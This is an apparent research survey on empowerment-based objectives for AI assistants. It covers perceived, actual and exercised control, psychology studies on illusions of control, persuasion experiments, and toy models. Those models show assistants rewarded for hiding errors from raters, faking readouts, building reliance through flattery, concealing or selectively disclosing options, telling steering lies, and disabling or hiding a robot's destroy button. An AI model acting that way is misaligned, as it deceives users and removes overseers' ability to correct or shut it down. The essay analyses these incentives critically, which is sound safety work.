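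Lang and colleagues give a software version of this problem. An assistant tries to install a driver and a second package, and it can discard any error messages instead of writing them to the log. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the rater may think the assistant never tried to install it, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. Training favours hiding the errors when the rater considers a hidden failure unlikely enough. In experiments with simulated raters, the switch to hiding errors came exactly at the threshold the theory predicted.

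Their theorem doesn't cover a system that writes the evidence itself, because they assume that observations depend only on the state of the world. They mention a harder problem in which an AI manages someone's assets and reports gains that do not exist.

Faked readouts mislead the person as the dummy panel does, but through a sensor. The dummy panel gives them a false belief about a lamp they can see, whereas with a faked screen they can know exactly which message follows each button and be wrong only in believing that the message reports the state of the lamps. Replacing V with W doesn't solve this if outcomes are still screen messages, because a faked screen also gets the full 2 bits under W. Even if the designer defines outcomes as the lamps themselves, the assistant needs information about them from something other than the screen it controls.

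### Advice that people stop checking

People may also stop testing because the assistant has usually been right. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an advisor that can only send messages. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance changes from one round to the next:

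next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η measures how strongly the current message builds reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. Oberman's example is someone who asks for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

The advisor maximises the approval it receives. A plain, maximally helpful answer builds no reliance. A flattering or engaging message builds some, but costs c in immediate approval because it is slightly less useful. Approval also includes a bonus of αε, on the assumption that people who defer to the advisor second-guess it less and rate the same answer more highly. Building reliance is therefore an investment, which pays if the advisor values the future enough. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the condition is

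γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

If α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and there is no fading, the threshold is about 0.909. An advisor with γ = 0.95 is therefore patient enough to cultivate reliance when the relationship has no fixed end. By Oberman's formulas, it does so for 64 rounds and stops when the person follows its advice 47% of the time. If reliance instead resets to zero after each session, a reliance-building message in the first round adds 0.097 of later approval over 15 rounds and 0.102 over 16. Only the second figure exceeds c, so the best policy cultivates reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

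Oberman measures the person's power by what they can guarantee for themselves whatever the advisor says. The main result is that greater reliance never increases this guarantee and can reduce it, whatever the person wants. A check at launch offers no protection, because the advisor's messages later change the reliance the check measured. An external cap on ε limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose, and short enough sessions remove the incentive to cultivate reliance. Neither measure reverses harm the advice has already done.

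On the working panel, the model produces an illusion of control without any false statement about the buttons. Suppose the assistant always recommends button 1 and the person follows the advice 47% of the time. The channel from the button the person would have chosen to the lamp that lights then has a capacity of only 0.85 bits. If the person thinks they could ignore the advice whenever they liked, they still believe they have 2 bits.

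The result about the guarantee requires that messages can recommend anything the person could do, which is realistic for a language model. It also assumes that people either obey a message or ignore it. This excludes, for example, a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Oberman shows that leaving such people out overstates their loss, but whether their guarantee falls steadily as reliance grows is an open question. The model also represents reliance as one number, although people may trust an assistant about driving and not about medicine, and it holds their unassisted skill fixed. The incentive to cultivate reliance comes entirely from the approval bonus, so if α is zero, the advisor simply answers the question. Oberman assumes this bonus and does not estimate it from data on real users.

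## Evidence on how well people judge their own control

The argument about illusions of control has two factual premises, that people misjudge how much control they have and that an assistant can change that judgement. Psychologists have studied the first since the 1970s, mostly by giving people a task with a random outcome and asking how much they influenced it. Evidence on the second comes from recent experiments with AI chatbots and from records of how people use them.

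### Control over chance events

Ellen Langer named the effect in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). In her best-known experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some picked their own ticket, and others were handed one. When someone later offered to buy the ticket back, the workers who had picked theirs wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96. Every ticket had the same chance of winning, so picking one gave a worker 0 bits of control over whether they won. Langer concluded that people treat a game of chance like a game of skill if it has features of one, such as a choice. But she measured asking prices rather than beliefs about the odds, and people may ask more for a ticket simply because they would regret selling it.

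In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked people about control directly. Students could press a button or leave it alone, and a green light then either came on or did not. Afterwards they estimated how much control they had over the light. The correct answer is a difference between two probabilities:

control = P(light | press) − P(light | no press).

If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not the student presses the button, the student has no control over it. Students who were not depressed overestimated their control over such lights when the light came on often or when they wanted it to. They underestimated the control they did have when the outcome was unwelcome. The same group therefore made both the dummy-panel mistake of believing in nonexistent control and the hidden-panel mistake of overlooking real control. The depressed students were surprisingly accurate in all four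 experiments.

These estimates don't translate directly into C(V). A student who reports 50% control may believe the light comes on 75% of the time after a press and 25% of the time otherwise, which makes their perceived control 0.19 bits. If they instead believe it comes on half the time after a press and never otherwise, their perceived control is 0.32 bits. But both scales are zero exactly when pressing makes no difference, so a student who reports any control over an uncontrollable light has a C(V) that is too high.

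The way people test a button may explain some of the error. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2009) proposed in *Depressive Realism* that depressed people judge control more accurately because they press less often, not because they perceive more clearly. With the light that comes on 75% of the time whether or not anyone presses, someone who presses in 36 of 40 rounds will typically see it follow 27 presses, and will have only four rounds without a press for comparison. Someone who presses in 20 of the 40 rounds will see it come on about 15 times with a press and 15 times without, which makes the lack of control much easier to notice.

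This complicates the reply that experience corrects illusions of control. On a panel where no lamp ever lights, every press tests whether the button works. If a lamp often lights by itself, people also have to see what happens when they don't press the button. An assistant could then maintain the illusion by encouraging them to keep pressing.

### The failed replication

The 1979 results led to the theory of "depressive realism", which holds that depressed people sometimes see their situation more accurately than others do. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated the button task and did not find the effect. They used samples of 248 and 134 people and varied how much control people really had, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. People with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control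 in one sample, while symptoms did not predict any particular bias in the other.

The replication also raises doubt about whether ordinary people overestimate their control, which an assistant's designer needs to know. Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* reports Alloy's objection that the new team found no illusion of control in people who were not depressed. She considered this unusual and said it made the results hard to interpret. She also denied that the study was a direct replication. The new team repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings, and screened people for depression before the day of the test, so their mood could have changed.

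Alloy also noted that the new team asked people throughout the task how likely the light was to come on after a press, whereas the original researchers waited until the end. Being asked repeatedly might make people keep better track of what their presses do, in which case an assistant could weaken an illusion of control by asking similar questions. The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this, but they suggest that overestimating control depends on the task, so a designer can't assume it will happen every time someone presses a useless button.

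### Settings that do nothing

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in a paper also titled *The Illusion of Control*, built an experimental social media feed with settings that were supposed to change which posts appeared. Some settings worked and others acted at random. In an interview study and an online study, people were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked.

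When the feed didn't match their expectations, users often blamed themselves, even when the settings were random. A user who thinks "I must have set it wrong" has no reason to doubt that the setting works. The effect is the same as when a button fails and an assistant makes the excuse that the power was off, except that here users supply the excuse themselves.

Vaccaro and colleagues deliberately chose settings whose effects are hard to check. Few people could say which posts they would have seen otherwise, whereas anyone can see whether a lamp is lit. The finding about satisfaction is also weaker evidence than a finding about beliefs, because people may enjoy having a setting without being sure it works. But if designers measure control by asking users how happy they are with it, useless settings could raise the score.

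### Which kinds of control people prefer

Even people who understand their options perfectly may not value them according to channel capacity. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, define the sense of control as how ready someone is to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet. They tested this with 71 people and 12 virtual rooms, each a three-by-three grid in which a gold coin would appear at random in one of the outer cells. The rooms differed in how many actions they offered and how predictable the results were. Participants chose which of two rooms they would rather be in without knowing where the coin would be. They knew that the experimenter would then pick the best available action for them. Each person made 132 such choices.

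For example, suppose Room A has two actions, each of which always leads to its own cell. Room B also has two actions, but each leads to either of two cells with equal probability, and all four cells are different. The capacity is 1 bit in both rooms, because the final cell always identifies the action. The chance of collecting the coin is also 1/4 in both, because two of the eight outer cells are always within reach in Room A, while each of four is within reach half the time in Room B. Someone who prefers Room A therefore values certainty, and someone who prefers Room B values having more possibilities.

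Modirshanechi and colleagues' measure can represent either preference. For each cell, it takes the highest probability of reaching that cell with a single action. A parameter ℓ then determines whether cells a person is certain to reach count for more or less than cells they might reach. This measure best explained the choices of 50 people and predicted more than 80% of those choices. Of the 50, 32 favoured possibility and 18 favoured certainty. Another 17 people seemed to just count the actions, and a model with a separate value for each room best fitted the remaining four.

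The result suggests that no single formula captures what everyone means by control. It provides little evidence about misjudgement, because participants learned how the rooms worked before they chose, and the theory assumes that people know the effects of their actions or believe they do. Modirshanechi and colleagues also did not ask how much control people felt they had in each room. The only self-reports they used came from two questionnaires, one about intolerance of uncertainty and one about whether people think their own actions determine what happens to them. One component of the answers, which explained 11% of the variation, had a correlation of 0.45 with the logarithm of ℓ. People who attributed more to their own actions tended to favour possibility, but the researchers say they need more data to examine this relationship.

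### Useful models that leave things out

A gap between V and W need not be a mistake, because people often leave details they don't need out of their picture of the world. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, studied how 70 people choose the level of detail. Participants played alchemists with a set of flasks, whose temperatures, colours and weights affected one another by hidden rules. At each step, they changed one property of one flask and chose whether to see the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Fine readings distinguished more values but were noisier. At the end of each of four tasks, participants reported the rules they had found and used them to pursue goals, such as bringing a flask to a certain weight.

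Participants chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine detail 38% and coarse detail 19%. The share for medium rose from 35% to 46% over the four tasks. Across participants, using medium detail more often correlated modestly with achieving more goals (0.24), and using fine detail more often correlated modestly with achieving fewer (−0.29). But people did not do reliably better on tasks where they used medium detail more than they usually did, so the experiment does not establish that the choice of detail caused the difference.

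Dai and colleagues compared several explanations for these choices. The best predictor was "representational empowerment", which applies the idea of capacity to a person's own model of the world. The inputs are changes the person could make to the model, and the outputs are the resulting models. In this experiment, the researchers compared models by the goals each would let a person achieve. The score therefore differs from C(V), which measures how much control someone would have if their current model were correct.

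In simulations that Dai and colleagues ran alongside the experiment, fine readings distinguished eight levels of a property and coarse readings distinguished two. Someone who believes they can set a property precisely to any of eight levels has 3 bits of perceived control, compared with 1 bit for two levels. An assistant that maximises C(V) would therefore have a reason to push people towards more detailed models even when a simpler one served their goals better. It could also treat a sensible simplification as a deficit to correct.

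Other work gives more support to the reply that people will find out the truth by themselves. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that both children and adults are sensitive to how controllable and how variable an effect is when they experiment with causes. They argue that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases a person's empowerment. This is plausible of what people can achieve with their actions, but it isn't true of C(V), which falls when someone learns that their panel is a dummy.

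### Whether assistants can change beliefs

The AI systems in the following studies were not trained on an empowerment objective. The evidence therefore bears on the argument's premises but not on its conclusion that an assistant rewarded for perceived control would create illusions.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to give their view of a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. They then learned more about the subject and gave their view again. About a third read flip cards with arguments that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had instructions to pursue a hidden goal by arguing for one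 side.

One version of these instructions told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The other gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The table below gives the percentage of people whose view changed in the intended direction. A view counts as stronger if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and as reversed if it crossed the midpoint. Each percentage includes only people whose starting view made that change possible.

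| Subject | Change in view | Flip cards | AI with hidden goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy | Reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | Stronger | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance | Reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | Stronger | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model had its largest effect in finance, where it also influenced what people did with money. About 60% of people who talked to the version given only a hidden goal staked a bonus on their chosen investment strategy, as did 62% of those who talked to the manipulative version, compared with 52% of those who read the cards.

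In health, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did (odds ratio 0.73, statistically significant). It also reversed fewer views, but that difference could be due to chance. The manipulative version strengthened about as many views as the cards and reversed more.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest two reasons for the health result. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, possibly because of its safety restrictions. The model was always compared with one-sided cards, so its effect can look weak because the cards were persuasive. Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two, so an assistant's ability to change beliefs in one setting is a poor guide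 to its ability in another.

Manipulative language was not a reliable sign of influence. In the policy conversations, an automated rater found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the other version, yet the two versions changed people's views to a similar extent. The exact rates are uncertain because the rater was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. Even so, a designer worried about illusions of control could not rely on checking an assistant's messages for threats and guilt trips.

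These experiments show that a chatbot can change people's opinions in a single conversation. But none of the opinions was about how much control the person had, and most of the questions, such as whether to support a policy or prefer a riskier fund, had no correct answer. People may resist a false claim about a button in front of them more than an argument about a fictional investment fund. Akbulut and colleagues also did not test how long the changes lasted.

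### False beliefs in everyday conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examines real conversations in which an assistant may have distorted someone's beliefs. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. By this definition, convincing someone that a dummy panel works disempowers them, even though C(V) rises. But the definition leaves out actual control, so someone who knows that their panel is a dummy is not disempowered in this sense, even though C(W) is 0 bits.

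The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They used another Claude model to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's view of reality. A severe rating meant the assistant had confirmed a delusion or made up information. In a test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale.

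Severe potential for distortion occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Milder cases occurred in about 1 in 60 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary. In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The true rate of adoption is probably higher, since people who act on a false belief may never return to the conversation to mention it.

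The assistant mostly agreed emphatically with a false belief the user already held, and the user then built on its agreement. It seldom invented the belief. Such agreement can easily raise perceived control, because someone who hopes that a panel works needs only to be told that it does. Some of the conversations involved exaggerated control, as when the assistant confirmed a user's claim to have supernatural abilities. In others, a user who came to believe that intelligence agencies were behind everyday events may have felt less in control than they really were. The researchers counted many kinds of distortion, including false beliefs about other people's thoughts, so their rates are not rates of illusory control.

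In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more positive ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were below average when users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message the assistant wrote and then regretting it. People can notice that kind of harm, but they usually think their false beliefs are true. For the same reason, designers can't rely on users' complaints to detect illusions of control.

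The ratings do not prove that people prefer to be misled, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users. *Who's in Charge?* also reports a test with 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies. The researchers generated 32 replies to each prompt and selected among them with a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting the replies with the best scores did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. Standard training of this kind may therefore reward distortion less strongly than users' ratings would, but it does not reliably discourage it.

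An assistant can also give people a false impression of its work by omission, for example by not mentioning that a missing file stopped it from finishing.

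## How scoring the true environment rewards hiding and selective disclosure

An assistant that maximises actual control, C(W), gains nothing by telling someone that a dead panel works, because the lie doesn't change the wiring. It also gains nothing, at least immediately, by pointing out a button they have overlooked, because C(W) counts everything a person's actions could do, including actions they would never think of taking. If the score also covers the situations the person gets into later, the assistant can score higher by hiding some of the person's options from them.

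### Whether an unknown option counts as control

In *Ability and Possibility*, Schwarz discusses Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. The safe would open if she happened to enter the right numbers, yet it seems false that she can open it.

This is awkward for a standard analysis of "can", on which something can happen if the relevant facts allow it. The analysis works for "Hydrangeas can grow here", which is true if the soil and climate are suitable. But the facts about Maisy's fingers and the lock also allow her to open the safe, so the analysis implies that she can. A reader's comment on Schwarz's blog describes the proposed solution as distinguishing an "effective" sense of "can" from a "transparent" one. Maisy can open the safe in the effective sense because one of the actions available to her would open it, but not in the transparent sense, because she doesn't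 know which action that is.

C(W) follows the effective sense. Suppose the safe takes a five-digit code, and a wrong entry locks it for good. The true channel has 100,000 inputs and two outcomes, so its capacity is 1 bit. Maisy thinks each code has the same 1-in-100,000 chance of working, so all the rows of her table are identical and her perceived control is 0 bits. Salge and colleagues note that an agent can lose all its empowerment when it can't tell apart the states that determine what its actions do.

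Computer scientists meet the same problem when they specify what a robot or program can achieve. One of their tools is alternating-time temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this agent has a strategy that ensures the goal, whatever the others do". In this logic, agents always know the current state of the world. Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004) examined an extension that represents what agents know, and they distinguished knowing that one has a suitable strategy from knowing which strategy it is. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*.

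The difference is the order of "every" and "some". Maisy knows *de dicto* that she can open the safe if, for every code it might have as far as she knows, some entry would open it. She knows it *de re* if some single entry would open it for every one of those codes.

Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, build on this work with a story about a robber and a banker. The banker sets the code of a safe inside a vault, and anyone who types the wrong code gets locked in. They distinguish four levels of ability, which look like this for the robber:

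1. The robber knows a plan that will open the safe.
2. The robber knows that such a plan exists but not what it is. For example, the banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch, so "type 23087" would work.
3. A workable plan exists, but the robber may not even know that there is one.
4. The robber might happen to do the right thing, but no plan they could follow guarantees it. "Type 00000 if the code is 00000, and 00001 if it is 00001" would succeed every time, but only someone who can see the code could carry it out.

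Someone who has never noticed a door in their room is at level 3, and one sentence from an assistant could take them to level 1. C(W) is the same at every level. For the safe, it is 1 bit whichever code the banker has set, even though each code requires a different entry.

Jamroga and Ågotnes also point out an oddity in counting plans that the robber can't identify. The robber has no plan that is sure to work until the banker sets the code, and then has one despite learning nothing new. An assistant could use this to raise C(W). If a safe picks a new random code after each entry, every entry has the same small chance of success, so C(W) is 0 bits. The assistant can raise it to 1 bit by making the safe keep one random code and telling nobody the code.

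There are still reasons to count unknown options. On the view that freedom is the absence of interference, a person in a room with an unnoticed door is not a prisoner, and a guard who locked the door would take something away from them. People can also use what others know. In another of Jamroga and Ågotnes's examples, a company hires consultants to work out when and how to start production. The staff don't need to find the right strategy themselves, as long as the consultants can find it and the staff can carry it out. Similarly, a person whose assistant knows the code is better off than Maisy if the assistant will tell them.

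Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more strictly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a person to sense their surroundings, decide what to do and act, in a working loop. If they don't notice a door, the loop fails at the sensing stage. The paper also asks whether someone's decisions will make use of all the power they have. In its example, a farmer who can't cook goes hungry despite a great harvest.

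The stricter view suits an assistant better. A fire inspector checking what exits a building has should count a door that the person inside hasn't noticed. But an assistant that is supposed to help that person shouldn't get full credit for the door if it could have mentioned it and didn't.

### Why the assistant is indifferent to beliefs

The person at the hidden panel is wrong about buttons 3 and 4, but C(W) is 2 bits whatever the assistant says. The assistant therefore gets the same score whether it explains the buttons, stays silent or claims they are dangerous.

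When the options tie like this, any other term in the score decides what the assistant does. If the designer subtracts 0.1 for each message, silence scores 2, while the explanation and the lie both score 1.9. If the designer adds a reward for approval, the assistant has a reason to say whatever the person likes to hear.

This blind spot matters less when an agent scores its own options, which is the setting for which researchers first defined empowerment. In Salge and Polani's example, an agent at the edge of a cliff needs a correct model of what would happen if it stepped off, but it also decides whether to jump. When an assistant scores a human's options, the assistant has the model but the human makes the decision, so the human's score can include an option that only the assistant knows about.

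Using a longer horizon in the formula doesn't fix this, because the maximum then covers every sequence of actions, including those the person would never consider.

### How later states end the indifference

What the person knows starts to matter when the assistant's objective depends on which states the person will reach, because the assistant then has to predict what the person will do.

Salge and Polani give two examples of how much the prediction can matter. In a simulation, a robot shuts down whenever a human comes too close. Changing only the assumption about where the human was heading changed which positions gave the robot high empowerment. In a dungeon game, a computer-controlled companion avoided the player's line of fire because it assumed the player was equally likely to take any action, including shooting it. Once its designers had it assume the player was friendly, it was less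 likely to run away. Both examples concern an agent's own empowerment, but a human's future empowerment depends in the same way on what the human does.

An assistant that can talk is able to change the human's behaviour as well as predict it. Over two periods, its total score after sending message m is

total(m) = C(W in s₁) + Σ P(s₂ | m) C(W in s₂),

where s₁ is the person's present state and the sum runs over the states s₂ they might be in next. The message doesn't change the capacity of any state. It changes what the person believes, which affects what they do and therefore the probability P(s₂ | m) of ending up in each state.

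### The one-way door

Suppose a person spends two periods in a room and takes one action in each. The room has four buttons, each of which lights its own lamp, and a door that looks like part of the wall. The door leads to an empty cell where nothing the person does has any effect, and there is no way back. The person never uses the door if they don't know about it, but takes it half the time if the assistant tells them about it and where it leads.

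The room offers five distinguishable outcomes, so C(W) is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, while the person is there. In the cell it is 0 bits. If the assistant conceals the door, the person stays in the room and actual control totals 2.32 + 2.32 = 4.64 bits. If it discloses the door at the start, the person has a 50% chance of still being in the room for the second period, so the expected total is 2.32 + 1.16 = 3.48 bits.

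Concealment also scores higher on perceived control, but by a smaller margin. A person who doesn't know about the door thinks they have four options, or 2 bits, in each period, for a total of 4.00 bits. Someone who knows about it has correct beliefs, so their perceived control equals their actual control, which totals 3.48 bits.

The table also includes two other options for the assistant, walling up the door before the first period and mentioning it only at the start of the second, when no later score is at stake.

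| What the assistant does | Actual control, period 1 | Actual control, period 2 | Actual control, total | Perceived control, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals the door | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 4.64 bits | 4.00 bits |
| Mentions it only in period 2 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 4.64 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Walls it up | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits | 4.00 bits | 4.00 bits |
| Discloses it at the start | 2.32 bits | 1.16 bits | 3.48 bits | 3.48 bits |

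Comparing the hidden door with a walled-up one helps explain why scoring actual control rewards concealment so strongly. The person has the same four usable options in both cases, but the score is 0.64 bits higher with the hidden door because it includes an option that nobody will use. The other 0.52 bits of the gap between concealment and disclosure come from keeping the person out of the cell.

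A stricter answer to the question about Maisy's safe, in which the designer counts only options that the person knows about, would therefore solve only part of the problem. The hidden door would earn no credit, but concealment would still score 4.00 bits in total, 0.52 bits more than disclosure.

The two scores also differ in how likely an informed person must be to take the door before the assistant prefers to hide it. Under actual control, any chance is enough. Under perceived control, disclosure immediately raises the score because the person learns of a fifth option, so concealment has the higher total only if the person would take the door more than 28% of the time. At 10%, for example, disclosure gives 4.41 bits of perceived control and concealment gives 4.00.

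This protection weakens as the assistant looks further ahead, so an assistant designed to care about people's long-term freedom would gain more from hiding the exit than a short-sighted one. Over ten periods, perceived control favours concealment if an informed person would take the exit more than about 3.4% of the time in each period. If they would take it half the time, disclosure yields at most 4.64 bits in total over any number of periods, whereas concealment yields 23.2 bits of actual control over ten.

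The cell isn't necessarily a bad place, since a person who knows where the door leads and still takes it half the time presumably has a reason. But under both scores, leaving counts as a total loss. The same thing happens if a designer measures control only inside an app. Deleting an account then reduces a person's score to zero even though their life goes on as before, so the assistant would have an incentive not to mention that they can delete it.

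Pressing an off switch can also be irreversible. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* analyses a robot that helps someone and can disable two buttons, one that pauses the robot and one that destroys it. The robot's objective is based on goals, not on C(W). For most settings of the paper's model, the robot disables the destroy button, because losing its help would permanently reduce the person's power. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press either button or depends too heavily on its help. Under C(W), a robot could score even higher by leaving the destroy button connected and making sure that nobody finds it. The score would still count the person's ability to destroy the robot, and the robot would keep running.

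### Selective disclosure as steering

Now suppose the door leads to a richer room, with eight buttons and eight lamps, where actual control is 3 bits. Concealing the door still gives a total of 4.64 bits, but if the assistant discloses it and the person takes it half the time, the total is 2.32 + (2.32 + 3)/2 = 4.98 bits. The assistant therefore has a reason to disclose this door, because it gains when the person uses it, even though the person is no more entitled to know about it than about the door to the empty cell.

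In a room with both doors, the assistant can choose which one to mention. The first room then has six options, so C(W) is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Suppose a person who knows about one door takes it half the time, and a person who knows about both takes each door a third of the time and otherwise stays.

| What the assistant mentions | Actual control, total | Perceived control, total |
|---|---|---|
| Only the door to the richer room | 5.38 bits | 4.98 bits |
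| Neither door | 5.17 bits | 4.00 bits |
| Both doors | 4.45 bits | 4.45 bits |
| Only the door to the empty cell | 3.88 bits | 3.48 bits |

Both scores are highest when the assistant mentions only the richer room. Everything it says is true, so a check for false statements would find nothing wrong. But someone who would have liked the quiet of the cell never hears about it, and ends up in the richer room more often than if they had known about both doors. Full disclosure scores higher than silence under perceived control, because the person learns of two more options, but lower than silence under actual control, which already counts both doors.

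The assistant can also steer people by how it describes a door. If it praised the richer room so highly that everyone went there, actual control would rise by another 0.21 bits, to 5.58. The incentive to oversell comes from the number of buttons, regardless of whether the person would enjoy the room.

In other cases, the assistant can steer the person best with a full and honest warning. Suppose the person can see the door to the cell but doesn't know where it leads, and opens it a fifth of the time out of curiosity. In the original five-option room, if the assistant says nothing, the person has 4.18 bits of actual control over two periods. If knowing the truth would make the person avoid the door, telling them raises this to 4.64 bits. If the truth would make them want to leave, a convincing lie, such as that the door sets off an alarm, gives the same 4.64 bits. The objective therefore rewards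 whichever message keeps the person in the room, whether or not it is true.

This would bias an assistant against commitments. Many people gladly take a vow, settle in one town or train for a narrow profession, though each can close off later choices. An assistant that scored later options would have a reason to bring up the jobs that lead to many other jobs and leave out the ones that don't. A designer might accept leaving out some options to keep a list short, because people choose badly from long lists, but this assistant would leave out an option because of where it leads.

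### When withholding protects people

The obvious defence of the assistant is that decent people withhold information too. A friend might hide the car keys from someone who is drunk, and few people would tell a suicidal acquaintance that the roof door is unlocked. An assistant that told everyone about every option would seriously harm some of them.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* predicts, without formal proof, that its own robot would show this kind of restraint. When deciding whether to give someone the means to harm themselves, the robot would weigh the power they would gain now against what they might lose later. It would provide the means only if it thought the person would most probably not use them for self-harm. It would be even less willing to provide the means to harm others, because its objective penalises unequal power.

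The same reasoning can justify deception as well as silence. *A Fair Objective* also expects that its robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if knowing the truth would make them less able to reach their goals. For example, people might cooperate only if each wrongly expects the others to. The paper leaves open whether this would be undesirable, since the robot would do it only when it increased people's power overall. An assistant could defend hiding the one-way door in the same way, so we can't distinguish protection from concealment by whether an action raises the score.

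One difference is that the friend can say openly, "I've hidden your keys, and you'll get them back tomorrow." The drunk person then knows *de dicto* that there is a way to drive home, and can argue, ask somebody else or complain the next day. The person in the room with the one-way door doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Openness isn't always possible, since mentioning the roof could be dangerous. But the person may have agreed to such a rule when they were well, or someone else who has their interests at heart may be able to review the decision. A blanket duty to disclose would ignore these differences and also forbid silence about the roof.

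An accurate score should also count protection as a loss of control. Someone whose friend has hidden the keys can't drive home that night, and that is a real restriction, even if a wise one. C(W) doesn't count this restriction if the keys are in a drawer that the person could open but wouldn't think of opening. The assistant then gets credit both for the person's freedom to drive and for preventing the drive. In the room, this double credit makes a hidden door score 0.64 bits higher than a walled-up one.

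Even without the double credit, the scores would not account for what the person wants. The friend hides the keys because the drunk person, once sober, would not want to have driven. Suppose one person takes the one-way door half the time because they are confused, and another takes it just as often because they want to leave. Hiding the door protects the first person and traps the second. Both cases produce the same totals under C(W) and C(V), so neither score gives the assistant a reason to treat the two people differently.

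## Scoring how the human actually behaves

A designer who doesn't want to reward an assistant for options the person never uses can score exercised control, I(π, W), which depends on how the person actually acts. Lying to the person about what the buttons do can't raise this score directly, because W is the true channel, and a button they overlook adds nothing, because they never press it. But people act on their beliefs, so an assistant can still raise the score by changing what they believe.

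### What exercised control rewards

In the earlier example, the person knows that all four buttons light lamp 1, and the penalty is 0.5 for a repair and 0.1 for a message. Suppose they press only button 1, but would press all four equally often if they thought the buttons differed.

| What the assistant does | Net score, perceived control | Net score, actual control | Net score, exercised control |
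|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a repair that never happened | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Repairs the panel silently | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Repairs the panel and says so | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The honest repair scores highest only under exercised control. The lie scores zero because every button the person now presses lights lamp 1, and the silent repair scores zero because the person keeps pressing button 1.

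The score also rewards teaching in the hidden panel example. If the person learns what buttons 3 and 4 do and starts using all four equally, exercised control rises from 1 bit to 2. The score rises only if the person uses the buttons, so the assistant has less reason to exaggerate how reliable they are. On a panel that works 80% of the time, someone who presses all four buttons equally often produces 1.6 bits whether they think the buttons are unreliable or perfect. Under perceived control, the exaggeration raised the score by 0.4 bits.

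### Estimating influence from recordings

An assistant in a kitchen has neither the table W nor the probabilities π. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues therefore estimate their discounted version of exercised control from recorded behaviour.

They train three neural networks, each of which outputs a list of numbers. The first network receives the current situation and the actions of both the assistant and the human. The second receives the same information without the human's action, and the third receives a later state. Training makes the lists similar when the later state really followed that situation, and dissimilar when the pair comes from different moments. The similarity then approximates the logarithm of how much more likely the later state is after this situation than in general. Subtracting the second network's figure from the first's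 leaves, up to a constant,

log ( P(later state | situation, human's action) / P(later state | situation) ).

The assistant's reward is this difference, which would be 2 bits for each press on the working panel and 0 for each press on the dummy panel.

Myers and colleagues tested the method in a harder version of Du and colleagues' grid world, with up to ten blocks, and in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. With two blocks, their assistant did about as well as Du and colleagues' but learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. In a cramped kitchen in Overcooked, a simulated cook paired with the new assistant scored 91.3 on average, compared with 69.3 with a random assistant, 39.2 with one that inferred the cook's reward and 5.1 with one that used the older empowerment method. In another kitchen, the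 assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although a second pot was nearly full. This gave the cook's choice of pot more effect.

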